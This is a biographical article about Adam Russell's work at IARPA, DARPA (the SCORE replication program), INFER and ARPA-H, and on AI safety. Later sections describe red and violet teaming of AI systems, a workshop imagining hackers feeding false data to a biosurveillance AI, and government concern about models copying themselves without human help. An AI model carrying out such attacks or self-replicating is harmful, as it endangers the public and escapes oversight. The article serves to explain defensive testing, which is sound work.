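# Adam Russell: a career from anthropology to DARPA, ARPA-H and the US AI Safety Institute

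## Who is Adam Russell, and what did he do at IARPA and DARPA?

Adam H. Russell is an American anthropologist who has spent most of his career designing and running research programs for the US government. From April 2024 to January 2025 he was chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a government office for testing advanced AI models and the harm they could cause. Much of his earlier work is relevant to that job because it also dealt with how to assess something hard to measure, such as whether a person will keep a promise or whether a published finding is sound, well enough for an official to act on the result.

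Russell earned a bachelor's degree in cultural anthropology at Duke University. He then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and earned an M.Phil. and a D.Phil. in social anthropology, according to a biography from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Oxford's list of anthropology theses includes *Nurturing nature: men, steroids, and anthropology*, by "Russell, A.", from 2003. The thesis is probably his, although the list gives only the initial. The date fits, since he played rugby for Oxford from 1999 to 2002 (he also played for the United States). The subject fits his work in industry before he joined the government, when he led research on human performance for several agencies.

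### How an ARPA works

DARPA, founded in 1958, and the agencies the US government has since modeled on it are usually called ARPAs. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, serves the intelligence agencies, and ARPA-H, which Russell helped to start in 2022, funds health research. ARPAs pay universities and companies to attempt research that may well fail, in programs that last a few years.

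The program manager makes most of the decisions in such a program. The manager first answers the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of plain questions that includes "What are you trying to do?", then designs the program, chooses the teams and can end their funding. Managers usually serve a fixed term.

The call for proposals for one of Russell's own programs, DARPA's *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2018), illustrates how closely the agency supervises the research it funds. Teams had to submit a plan for all 36 months, but DARPA could decline to fund the second of the two phases. Each team had to send a technical report every month and host the program manager at least once every six months, and most milestones had numerical targets. Researchers doing the same work on a university grant would normally go much longer between checks.

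Russell held several of his later posts on Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments, in which a university or similar body lends an employee to a federal agency for a limited time but remains the employer. *Adam Russell*, his biography at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), lists three such assignments. He went to ARPA-H while at the University of Maryland, and later to the AI Safety Institute and the National Science Foundation while at ISI.

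### IARPA: whom can you trust?

Russell entered government in 2009 and became a program manager at IARPA. His program TRUST, short for Tools for Recognizing Useful Signals of Trustworthiness, started in 2010. It concerned trust between people and had nothing to do with machines, although "trustworthy" has since become a common word in AI policy. Intelligence officers often have to decide whether to believe someone, sometimes under stress and sometimes when the other person is lying. IARPA's *Tools for Recognizing Useful Signals of Trustworthiness (TRUST) Program* describes the aim as better tools for that decision.

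Unusually, TRUST looked for signals in the person doing the judging, whereas a polygraph records the body of the person being questioned. The hypothesis was that someone's body may register something about a partner that they could not put into words. The research teams had to detect such signals with sensors and devise experiments that resembled real situations closely enough for the results to be valid. A later IARPA page, *Tools for Recognizing Useful Signals of Trustworthiness (TRUST)*, names Ball Aerospace, InnoCentive and SRI International as the main contractors.

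The clearest published result came from a public contest, the INSTINCT challenge. IARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory used it to offer outsiders data from the first phase of TRUST. The contest's full name refers to "novel statistical techniques" for finding bodily correlates of trustworthiness. According to the government's case study, *INSTINCT challenge*, entrants were asked to write an algorithm that better predicts whether an individual will prove trustworthy. Russell said at the launch that knowing whom to trust is "especially vital for many intelligence community missions", ExecutiveGov reported.

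Thirty-nine entrants submitted algorithms over 70 days, and seven beat a baseline fixed in advance. According to AFCEA's *IARPA Names Winner of Trust Research Challenge*, the $25,000 prize went to two researchers at BAE Systems, Lau and Kuzdeba, who used people's heart rates and reaction times to predict whether their partners would keep a promise. Their method raised the number of accurate predictions by 15 percent. IARPA evaluated the entries on new data, which matters because the best of 39 algorithms will always look impressive on the data used to tune it. But the 15 percent figure measures improvement rather than overall accuracy, so an interviewer could not tell from it how often the method would misjudge a stranger. The experiment with promises also differed greatly from an interview with an informant.

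Another of his IARPA programs, SHARP (Strengthening Human Adaptive Reasoning and Problem-solving), examined whether training and similar interventions can make healthy adults better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, and how researchers could tell real improvement from the effects of practicing the test.

### DARPA: testing the methods of social science

Russell moved to DARPA in July 2015 and gained the nickname "DARPAnthropologist". His attention shifted from measuring people to the reliability of the sciences that study them.

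He gave his reasons on the agency's podcast. Acquisition Talk's *DARPA anthropologist talks culture, science, teamwork, and replication* quotes him as saying that cultural anthropology "really studies the world we make for ourselves". He called economies, organizations and identities "collective fiction" because people make them real by agreeing to believe in them, an idea he credited to Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*. This makes it harder to study them with methods borrowed from physics. An economist who models a financial crash, for example, may lead people to believe that one could occur, and so help to cause it.

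Hoffman (2017), summarizing the podcast, reports that Russell wanted new experimental designs and tools for social science, with results reliable enough to guide national security decisions. In its biography of him, DARPA calls this interest "big validation", which means checking the basic measures of social science on a large scale.

Two of his DARPA programs dealt with the methods of social science. Next Generation Social Science set out to build tools for social experiments much larger than a university laboratory can run, and its first test case was how separate individuals come to share a group identity. Ground Truth used simulated societies instead of real people. Some teams wrote simulations with hidden rules of cause and effect, and other teams tried to work out those rules using the ordinary methods of social science. Their answers could be checked against the actual rules, which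 is impossible with a real society, so the exercise measured how good the methods are.

### SCORE: a confidence score for research

The SCORE program applied the same idea to the published literature. The Defense Department uses social and behavioral research to plan how to deter an enemy or reduce extremism, but studies differ widely in whether anyone else can get the same result, according to DARPA's *SCORE*. The New York Times (2026) credits Russell with the idea for the program, which he imagined as a kind of credit score for science.

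A confidence score is an estimate of how likely a published claim is to hold up when someone tests it again. Russell planned for software to calculate it from many weak signals. Some come from the paper itself, such as the sample size, or whether the authors announced their research plan in advance and shared their data. Valdosta State University's *DARPA Officer Talks Social and Behavioral Science Reliability Initiative*, a summary of an interview with Russell, mentions signals from outside the paper, including the reputation of authors and institutions, funding sources, retraction rates and social media comments. Each signal can mislead, since a famous author may be careless, for example, and an author who knows the signals can fake some of them. The 2018 call therefore required tests of whether people could game the algorithms. It also excluded "blackbox" systems, whose scores nobody could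 explain to a user at the Defense Department.

Three groups did the work, and no organization could belong to more than one. The first group collected claims from papers and retested a sample of them. The second asked human experts to predict which claims would hold up when retested, aiming for at least 80% accuracy. The third built the algorithms, which had to score a claim in under 30 minutes by the end. Their overlap with the best expert method also had to increase over time, reaching 95% in month 36.

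A weakness of that last target is that it rewarded agreement with the experts rather than with the retests. An algorithm that perfectly copied experts who are right four times in five would be wrong about the same fifth of claims. DARPA's choice is understandable, since algorithms need many examples to learn from, and experts could score thousands of papers in a year while the teams could retest only a few hundred claims.

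Work began in 2019. Russell designed the project and managed it until he left DARPA in 2020, and the people who continued it produced the results. They numbered 865 by the end, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), an announcement by the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the retesting. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and put parts of that sample through three tests. *Nature* published the main results in April 2026.

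#### Same data, same analysis

Reproduction, the least demanding test, repeats a paper's original calculation on its original data. The teams often could not start, because data was available for only 24% of the 600 papers they looked at. They attempted 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54%, and at least approximately the same result for 74%.

The exact reproduction rate was 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census. Much of the failure may therefore come from missing instructions rather than wrong findings, though a reader of the paper can't tell which.

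#### Same data, other analyses

Any dataset allows several defensible analyses, and the published one may happen to give a favorable result. For the robustness test, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers as they thought best. The teams compared the results using Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size on which 0.2 counts as small. Only 34% of the new analyses came within 0.05 of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2. In 74% of the new analyses, the analyst drew the same conclusion as the original paper, while 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive and 2% found the opposite.

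#### New data

Replication is the hardest of the three because it means testing a claim again with new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Some teams recruited new participants, while others found existing data that the original authors had not used. Independent reviewers and, where possible, an original author checked each design beforehand. The new samples were large enough that the typical attempt had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

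Just under half of the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Counting each claim separately gives 55.1%. The new result was significant in the opposite direction for roughly one paper in ten. The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

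The figure has several limitations. The teams retested only positive findings, and results selected for being high tend to be lower the next time even when nothing is wrong. They also chose papers they had the money and expertise to retest, so the 164 papers are not a random sample of the 3,900. One failed replication does not refute a finding, because the replication may itself have gone wrong or differed from the original in a way nobody noticed. The differences between fields look too small to support a ranking. Education was highest at 63.1% and economics lowest at 42.5%, but the education figure is based on 13 papers.

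#### Thirteen ways to count

Statistical significance is only one way to judge whether a finding has replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

| Criterion | The finding has replicated if... | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | old and new data together give a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
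| Small telescopes | the new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Prediction interval | the new effect lies in the range to expect, given the imprecision of both studies | 51.2% |
| Statistical significance | the new data alone give a significant effect in the original direction | 49.3% |
| Original interval | the new effect lies within the original study's margin of error | 38.6% |
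| Bayes factor | the new data favor an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35.5% |
| Replication interval | the original effect lies within the new study's margin of error | 28.6% |

An invented example, based on the median figures in the *Nature* paper, shows why. Suppose a study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. The replication's margin of error (its 95% confidence interval) runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. That range excludes zero, so the effect is significant and the finding has replicated by that test. But the range also excludes 0.25, so the finding fails the strictest criterion in the table. The replication's 0.10 is also just outside the original study's margin of error, which runs from about 0.12 to 0.37, so the finding fails that test too. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is well above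 zero, so by that test the finding has replicated.

The criteria measure different things, so their results can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a training course has any effect can reasonably use significance, but someone budgeting for how much good it will do needs the size of the effect, for which the lower half of the table is more useful. The 74.8% deserves the least weight because pooling includes the original results, which were all positive since the teams had selected positive ones. A small part of the spread also arises because some criteria fitted only certain kinds of study, and the narrowest applied to 108 of the 164 papers.

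A confidence score is a forecast, so its designer has to decide what it forecasts before anyone can say whether it was right. According to the Center for Open Science, the various measures of repeatability and credibility in SCORE were only weakly related, so a paper that did well on one test could easily do badly on another.

#### Could anyone predict the outcome?

People could predict fairly well which claims would replicate. One team had groups of experts hold a structured discussion of each claim before judging it. Another ran prediction markets, where participants trade on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast. By the most favorable measure for each, the groups were right 76% of the time and the markets 78%. Both fell just short of the 80% DARPA had asked for, but about half of the papers replicated, so a coin toss would have been right only about 50% of the time.

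Three teams built automated systems, which did worse. One was a market in which all the traders were bots. None of the systems consistently predicted which claims would replicate. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that the software was "picking up some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use on its own. SCORE therefore did not produce what it was created for, an automatic score at least as good as an expert's. Because the program began in 2019, the result is a poor guide to what the language models of late 2026 could do with the same material, most of which the teams have made public.

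In the *Times* article, Russell said he had hoped that officials could pick out a finding solid enough to base a policy on, and say of a weaker one that "this might make for a book in the airport". He added, "I knew this was a wicked problem." In the earlier interview, when he still ran the program, he was asked whether science would ever solve the problem completely. He answered, "I don't think irreproducibility will ever not be a feature of research." He thought researchers could learn where and why it happens, and limit the damage.

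## What did he do at ARPA-H, and what did he conclude about failure?

After leaving DARPA in 2020, Russell became chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland, one of 14 university research centers affiliated with the Defense Department. His best-known project there was INFER, in which members of the public predicted events. It continued his interest in predictions that are later checked, as in SCORE, where experts and algorithms had predicted the results of experiments.

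### INFER: forecasts from a crowd

INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site that a Georgetown University research center had started in early 2020. Russell announced the change in a January 2022 letter to forecasters, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. He told them that US policymakers would now set the questions and use the answers to make decisions about policy and resources. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $8 million over two years for two forecasting platforms he led.

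Participants estimated the probability of an event, explained their reasoning and could update their estimate at any time. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the crowd forecast was at first a simple average, and the organizers planned to give more weight later to people with good records. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* gives the example of three people who put the chance of a canceled Olympics at 80%, 65% and 90%, which makes their joint forecast about 78%.

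INFER measured accuracy with the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. The usual form of the score squares the gap between each probability and what happened (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst. Squaring penalizes a confident mistake much more than a cautious one.

For one question from May 2022, forecasters predicted where the United States would rank that year in "AI skills penetration", a measure based on how many LinkedIn members have AI skills. By the end, the crowd of 55 forecasters gave third place a 57% chance and "4 or lower" only 21%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022). The United States ranked fourth or lower. The final forecast has a Brier score of about 0.99, worse than the 0.75 it would have earned by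 giving each of the four answers 25%. A single miss shows little, though, because events with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five. On other questions, forecasters predicted which country would come second in citations of high-impact AI papers, how many computer chips China would make, and whether the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would announce plans for a factory in Europe.

Russell said in Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* that there was strong evidence that expertise "is not a good predictor of being right", although detailed technical explanations do need experts. ARLIS advised officials to listen to both experts and crowds, and to include experts in the crowds.

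The research organization RAND took over the platform in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The program has since closed. Its archive lists 298 scored questions and about 200,000 forecasts by 3,433 people.

### Starting ARPA-H

President Biden proposed ARPA-H in April 2021 and asked Congress for $6.5 billion. In March 2022, Congress provided $1 billion, to be spent by the end of September 2024. It also let the agency hire staff outside civil service rules and skip the government's traditional review of research proposals.

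The law didn't specify where in the health department ARPA-H would sit. Health Secretary Xavier Becerra had 30 days to decide, according to *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (Sekar and Gallo, 2022). He placed it inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, although ARPA-H's director would report to him. Representative Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the bill to create ARPA-H, called this "an opportunity squandered", according to the Report on Research Compliance (2022). She wanted an independent agency that took risks, and thought Becerra had chosen a bureaucratic structure instead. NIH normally relies on outside reviewers rather than a program manager to assess proposals, so the critics had reason to worry that ARPA-H would adopt NIH's practices. In May 2023, ARPA-H was still inside NIH but had a separate budget, according to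 *ARPA-H*, a presentation by one of the agency's office directors (Roberts, 2023).

Becerra named Russell acting deputy director of ARPA-H on May 25, 2022, and Russell started in June. HHS, Becerra's department, assigned him to build the agency's administrative structure and oversee the hiring of its first operational staff. Since there was no director yet, he also led the agency.

Russell later described his position in a magazine essay, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023). He called himself the agency's "very temporary, de facto leader" and said he had no real authority, an uncertain budget and a small staff with little ARPA experience. Members of Congress watched closely and disagreed about what the agency was for. Most importantly, he could not hire program managers. NIH officials expected to recruit 30 to 40 of them, but only after a director arrived,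 so research programs had to wait too.

He could still influence how the agency would work. At a June meeting of NIH advisers, one member asked why words such as "dynamic" could describe how ARPA-H would choose projects but not the rest of the research NIH funds. According to the Report on Research Compliance, Russell replied that ARPA-H might ban such words because it would ultimately judge researchers by measurable progress. In September he presented drafts of the agency's mission and its Heilmeier questions, which the first director would have to approve.

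That director, the biotechnologist Renee Wegrzyn, took office on October 11, 2022. Russell had always planned to return to ARLIS once ARPA-H was running, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Scientist Tapped to Lead New Federal Biomedical Agency*. He probably left around the end of 2022. ARPA-H announced a new deputy director, Susan Monarez, on January 6, 2023, and by February 21 INFER was describing Russell as a research scientist at ARLIS. ARPA-H's first program managers also started in February.

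### Intelligible failure

Russell's essay appeared in the Fall 2023 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, but he was already working on its main idea at ARPA-H. His September 2022 slides, *ARPA-H*, include the heading "Intelligible failure" above the line "The only real failure is the one we learn nothing from."

Russell begins by saying that people know little about what makes an ARPA succeed. There are too few of these agencies to compare properly, yet many people recommend staying agile while building continuity, or ending many ideas early without ever ending a good one by mistake. He treats each piece of advice as an untested prediction of the form "if you do x, you will get y".

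He then distinguishes technical failures from mistakes. A team that competently tries a new way to deliver a drug and finds that it doesn't work has had a technical failure, while a team that mislabels its samples has made a mistake. An agency that never has a technical failure may also be making a mistake, by choosing only safe projects. Russell cites an unofficial consensus that between 5% and 30% of an ARPA's programs should succeed.

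If most programs fail, the agency needs to learn from the failures. Russell therefore wants it to collect data, which could include managers' own forecasts of success and reviews afterward of what went right and wrong. The agency could then use the data to test the advice about ARPAs. Russell admits that testing the advice is very hard, because nobody is sure how to measure an ARPA's impact. He expects reluctance to be an even bigger obstacle, because a record of failures gives critics something to attack and an ARPA has few career employees to defend it.

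Suppose, for example, that a manager funds 20 projects and writes down each one's estimated chance of success before work begins.

| Manager's forecast | Projects | Successes to expect | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The manager judged the long shots well but was too confident about the rest. Bad luck could explain the shortfall, since a manager whose 60% forecasts were sound would see three or fewer successes about 5% of the time. Reviews of the seven failures might help show whether the cause was overconfidence or bad luck. If four failed because hospitals would not share patient data, the manager could secure the data first next time, or lower the forecast for any project that depends on it.

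A manager can forecast accurately without being ambitious. A manager who gives ten easy projects a 90% chance each, and sees nine succeed, has forecast perfectly but taken almost no risk. An agency would have to look at the forecasts as well as the results. It would also have to pool records from many managers, because an ARPA-H manager serves a three-year term, renewable once, and may finish only a few programs.

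### Six predictions

Russell adds six predictions of his own, expects at least a few to be wrong, and suggests how to check each one. He invented a word for each prediction, partly to acknowledge the idea that new words can help people think of new things.

| Russell's term | What he predicts | How he would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Endurgency | An agency does better if its staff share a lasting sense of the disaster it exists to prevent, as DARPA's do about Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 | Ask staff what that disaster is, and see whether agreement predicts impact |
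| Catechommitted | It does better if it really uses the Heilmeier Catechism to decide what to start and stop | See whether its successes and failures both came from the same principled process, and whether that predicts big achievements |
| Empathineering | It does better if it manages egos, incentives and fears as carefully as technology | Ask all staff, not just program managers, whether they are willing to risk failure, and see whether the answers predict impact |
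| Solvationism | It does worse if it protects its reputation by choosing problems that already have ready solutions | Estimate the risk of every project in advance and track how many fail |
| Badvocacy | It does worse if powerful supporters interfere in its decisions | Measure its freedom to make unpopular decisions, and see whether that predicts impact |
| Alienabling | It does better if it recruits people who move between fields, and does not rely only on established experts | Map researchers' networks, teams and funding to find such people, and check whether the agency recruits and supports them |

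The test for solvationism is the most practical, since an agency could run it on its own records. Most of the other tests need a measure of impact, which Russell says is missing. Cause and effect would also be hard to separate, because an agency's success may be what makes its staff unafraid of failure.

His second prediction is partly a complaint about how people use the Catechism. He had heard too many colleagues call it merely "suggestive", and he thought it was worse when someone decided by instinct and answered its questions afterward. The agency's stated reasons are then not its real ones, and the people it turns down have good reason to distrust it.

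### What the replies added

The magazine published five replies in early 2024 under the title *Embracing Intelligible Failure*. All were sympathetic, but several pointed to problems that better records alone would not solve.

One reply came from the president of Science Advisors, who had helped propose ARPA-H. The military can buy what DARPA develops, but ARPA-H has no built-in customer, so a treatment could pass every technical test and never reach patients. The writer wanted the government to take on some of that commercial risk. The reply also supports Russell's prediction that supporters would interfere. Disease advocacy groups and many universities had refused to back the new agency unless the legislation steered it toward their interests.

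The cofounder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was more concerned about politics. DARPA can keep its failures quiet because the Pentagon is secretive, but a health agency's failures are public. Some federal funders told the writer they had become more cautious after the uproar over Solyndra, a solar panel company that failed after receiving a federal loan. The reply suggests a prestigious award for managers whose worthwhile bets did not pay off. The award might help a manager's reputation, but it would do little to stop Congress from cutting the budget.

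The executive director of the Good Science Project replied that risk in science is hard to measure because researchers have no agreed definition of it. "High-risk" can mean that the team may be incompetent, that nobody may want the result, or that the idea may be technically impossible for now. An ARPA should seek out only the last kind of risk. Distinguishing the three would improve Russell's proposal, because a manager could forecast each one separately. In the invented example, a single figure of 60% would not show whether the manager had doubted the science or the hospitals.

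The most serious objection came from a physician at Stanford and the executive director of Blueprint Biosecurity. They accepted that agencies should learn from technical failures, but argued that accidents and misuse are different because people are harmed before anyone learns from them. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and some developed cancers that required amputation. The two writers wanted agencies to anticipate such harm and design against it from the start.

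They are right that Russell's method only suits failures that are small and contained enough for the agency to try again. His essay barely discusses any other kind. By then, ARPA-H had adopted a different tool for the problem, a question that managers had to answer before a program began.

### The question about misuse

The original Heilmeier Catechism has eight questions, which cover a program's aim, current practice, what is new, who cares, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the "exams" that will show whether it worked. ARPA-H added a question about how a program would ensure fair access, including through cost and ease of use, and another about how people might misperceive or misuse the program and how the agency could prevent that.

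ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), a guide for people applying to be program managers, explains what a good answer to the second would cover. Applicants had to consider whether "bad actors" could exploit the results, whether the program would put privacy or cybersecurity at risk, and how the public or other countries might misread it. Margonelli (2023) observed in an editor's essay that the question, unlike the older ones, gives people outside science a part in innovation. The same concern is central to violet teaming, Russell's approach to testing AI systems.

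The Institute for Progress cofounder credited Russell with adding questions about misuse and the spread of technology while he was starting ARPA-H, but the surviving slides don't show whether he did. On September 9, 2022, Russell showed an NIH council a draft of the usual eight questions. He marked only one part as new, which asked how to help make outcomes equitable, and the draft didn't mention misuse. When Roberts spoke to the same council on May 11, 2023, the list had ten questions, including the one on misuse. ARPA-H seems to have added it between those dates, a period when Russell and then Wegrzyn led the agency. Russell may have proposed it, but Wegrzyn had to approve the final list.

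Jason Matheny, not Russell, wrote the question, according to the Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* Matheny added it to the Catechism as director of IARPA, and ARPA-H adopted the same wording. In the same article, Russell defends adding questions. He calls an agency's ability to do so "another degree of freedom that should be embraced", provided that the agency then sticks to its list.

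ARPA-H has since dropped both additions. Its August 2026 guide, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions*, has only eight questions, and the section on risk no longer includes prompts about civil rights or dual use (whether someone could use a technology to cause harm). ARPA-H may still raise misuse with applicants later in the process, but the written guide now covers only risks to the program's own success, such as a technical dead end or doctors who are slow to adopt the result.

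## How did he come to AI safety, and what did he do at the US AI Safety Institute?

On July 10, 2023, Russell became director of the AI Division at ISI, the University of Southern California institute that still employs him. He already knew the division, which had more than 170 faculty members, researchers and graduate students, because he had funded some of its work while at DARPA. Cohen (2023) reports in *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute’s Artificial Intelligence Division* that ISI's executive director, Craig Knoblock, was pleased to hire someone who understood the agencies that fund much of the institute's research.

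Russell wanted the division to work on AI safety from the start. "It's our role to be in that mix", he told Cohen. He called his attitude "apocaloptimism", meaning that AI offers profound opportunities and serious risks, so nobody should ignore it. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024), he said he came up with the word while talking to Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director who wrote the question about misuse that ARPA-H later adopted.

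The division's motto under Russell was "H > AI", which according to ISI means ensuring that humans and their world are "greater than, greater because of, and greater with AI". The last two aims can conflict. A doctor who makes better diagnoses with an AI tool is greater with AI, but she is hardly greater because of it if she gradually loses the skill to notice the tool's mistakes.

In the podcast interview, Russell suggested that measuring "quorum intelligence" could show whether AI has the effect he wanted. He meant the intelligence of the whole network of people and tools that someone can draw on. ChatGPT may help one person write faster, but he wanted to know whether it also leaves the group knowing more. He had no method for measuring this and called the idea "wildly under-formed".

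In his plans for the division, "AI Now" meant helping social scientists use existing tools, and "AI Next" meant building systems that understand cause and effect or learn from groups of people. "AI in the Wild" meant studying what AI does for and to people who use it in ordinary life.

### Violet teaming

Russell published his first sustained statement on AI risk seven weeks after he took the job. He wrote it with Alexander Titus, a technologist who works on machine learning and biology. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Titus and Russell, 2023) surveys the dangers of AI and proposes "violet teaming" as a response. Titus and Russell credit the idea to Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had helped test GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023.

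The name "violet teaming" builds on older cybersecurity terms. In red teaming, testers attack a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. In blue teaming, defenders protect the system, including by designing safeguards and watching for attacks. Purple teaming combines the two in a single assessment of the technology. Violet teaming also considers the system's effects on institutions and the public, and makes social benefit part of the design from the start. The table shows what each might involve for an invented chatbot that helps people write to members of Congress.

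| Practice | What the team might do |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Try to make the chatbot write threats or impersonate real voters |
| Blue teaming | Block such requests and watch for accounts that produce hundreds of letters |
| Purple teaming | Attack the chatbot again after each repair, then repair whatever fails |
| Violet teaming | Do all of this, but also study how congressional offices would cope with a flood of convincing letters, and give them a tool for spotting mass-produced ones |

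The tool for congressional offices is closest to what Ovadya had in mind. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, he said that models like GPT-4 could damage public goods such as trust, so defending the model itself was not enough. Because he saw little economic incentive for companies to slow down, he wanted people who build defenses, such as software that detects fraud or manipulation, to get access to the technology as early as possible.

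Titus and Russell put more emphasis on the design of the AI system. They argue that a red team usually checks whether a model does what it should, but the model's effects also depend on people, who find uses and misuses that its designers never planned. Tests should therefore cover what people do "with, through, and because of" AI. For example, a student may write an essay with a chatbot, a swindler may deceive pensioners through one, and a teacher may stop setting essays because chatbots exist. Testing the model alone would not reveal the effect on the teacher, who may never use it. They add that this testing never ends, because new tools change how people behave.

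This is a good reason to test more than the model, but it sets a very demanding standard. Testers can watch 50 people use a chatbot for an afternoon, but a school system will only adapt to it after its release. Titus and Russell say that violet teaming could involve anything from the organization of a laboratory to the behavior of a whole population, but they don't give a procedure for either. They also use the term loosely. They say a DARPA program that made models harder to deceive pioneered violet work, although the program sounds much like ordinary security research.

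Their most detailed example comes from biotechnology. A model that designs useful proteins or genetic circuits might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. One safeguard is to screen a finished design before anyone makes it. Titus and Russell propose adding a check inside the model, which would look for risk factors such as virulence and transmissibility while the model generates the sequence. Developers could use constrained optimization, in which the model searches for the best design that meets a safety limit. They could also use adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberate attempts to defeat it. They would then compare the new model with an unconstrained one to see whether it was reliable at protein engineering but less useful for causing harm.

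The check might misjudge the danger of a sequence unlike any known one, and a false alarm could block a useful medicine. Anyone with full access to an open model might remove the check, although Titus and Russell mention research on "self-destructing" models that resist adaptation to harmful tasks. The example is also narrower than their main argument, since it tests sequences but leaves out the laboratory staff who would use the model. They report no experiment, and so give no evidence that the check, or violet teaming in general, would work.

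### The first trial of the idea

Titus presented violet teaming at the National Academies in October 2023, in *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation*. He later also joined USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), where violet teaming became one of his group's research areas, according to the *ISI Directory*.

The first account of violet teaming in practice appeared three years after the paper. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they organized on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for signs of dangerous organisms. They believe it was the first workshop of its kind. Titus advised them on the design.

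Groups of four or five experts followed one imaginary AI capability through three sessions of about an hour each. They began as advisers to the Defense Department, choosing the capability that would help biosurveillance most. Then they played a well-funded group planning a biological attack and considered whether the same capability would be worth acquiring. Finally, they played government managers who had to deploy it despite the problems they had found. The organizers told participants about the last session in advance, and thought people were franker about the risks because they knew they would get a chance to fix them.

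Public discussion at the time often focused on the danger that AI would help someone design a more harmful pathogen. The groups found that the capabilities they had chosen would only make an attacker's work slower and more complicated. They worried more that someone might feed the system false data or hack it, because a wave of false alarms could hide a real attack or destroy confidence in the system. One group imagined an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. It proposed that officials telephone the laboratory before acting on any result with serious consequences. In another case, the group changed a promising proposal after policy experts pointed out that it required legal powers the agency did not have.

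The telephone call is a good example of what violet teaming is supposed to add, since a team looking only for software repairs could easily have missed it. But Batalis and colleagues were assessing their own workshop and did not compare it with an ordinary red-team exercise. The same experts might have had the same ideas in any well-run discussion. Some of them worked with biosurveillance systems, but the system they discussed was imaginary, so nobody could observe how people behave when using it. The central claim of the 2023 paper therefore remains untested.

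### A science without a periodic table

In November 2023, Russell attended the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. He sat on panels that discussed the risk of losing control of AI and what scientists could do about the most advanced systems.

Russell afterward gave his clearest account of why AI safety needed better measurement in an interview with McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*. He said that companies were developing AI at "the speed of engineering", while research on its risks was moving at "the speed of science", which is much slower. A mature science has shared methods and standards, strong theory and a body of research that confirms earlier findings. He saw very little of that in AI safety. "We don't yet have a periodic table of AI safety", he said, comparing the field to the early days of chemistry, when people mixed things together to see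 what happened.

The periodic table lets chemists predict how an element will behave from its position. The equivalent for AI would let developers predict from a model's design whether it will be safe, instead of building it first and then looking for faults. Russell's demand for confirmatory research also recalls SCORE, his DARPA program to assess which published findings hold up.

He rejected the idea that researchers must choose between addressing the present harms of AI and preventing possible future catastrophes. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he argued that audits, greater transparency and more investment in safety would help with both. This is plausible for general tools, but less so for particular tests. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen does not measure whether it treats job applicants fairly, and an organization with few staff has to decide which test to develop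 first.

Russell also drew on the work of Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist who argued that people often treat things that don't fit their categories as dirty, dangerous or powerful. Russell thought AI was an example because it blurs the line between human and machine. He wondered whether societies could build on that reaction to create a taboo against using AI to make biological weapons, but doubted they could, since very few taboos are universal.

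### Why the government created the institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. The institute grew out of an agreement earlier in 2023, when the Biden administration persuaded many of the leading AI developers to let the government test new models before release. The main concerns were biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves without human help. Reich (2025), a former adviser to the institute, explained in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the government needed a body to design and run these tests.

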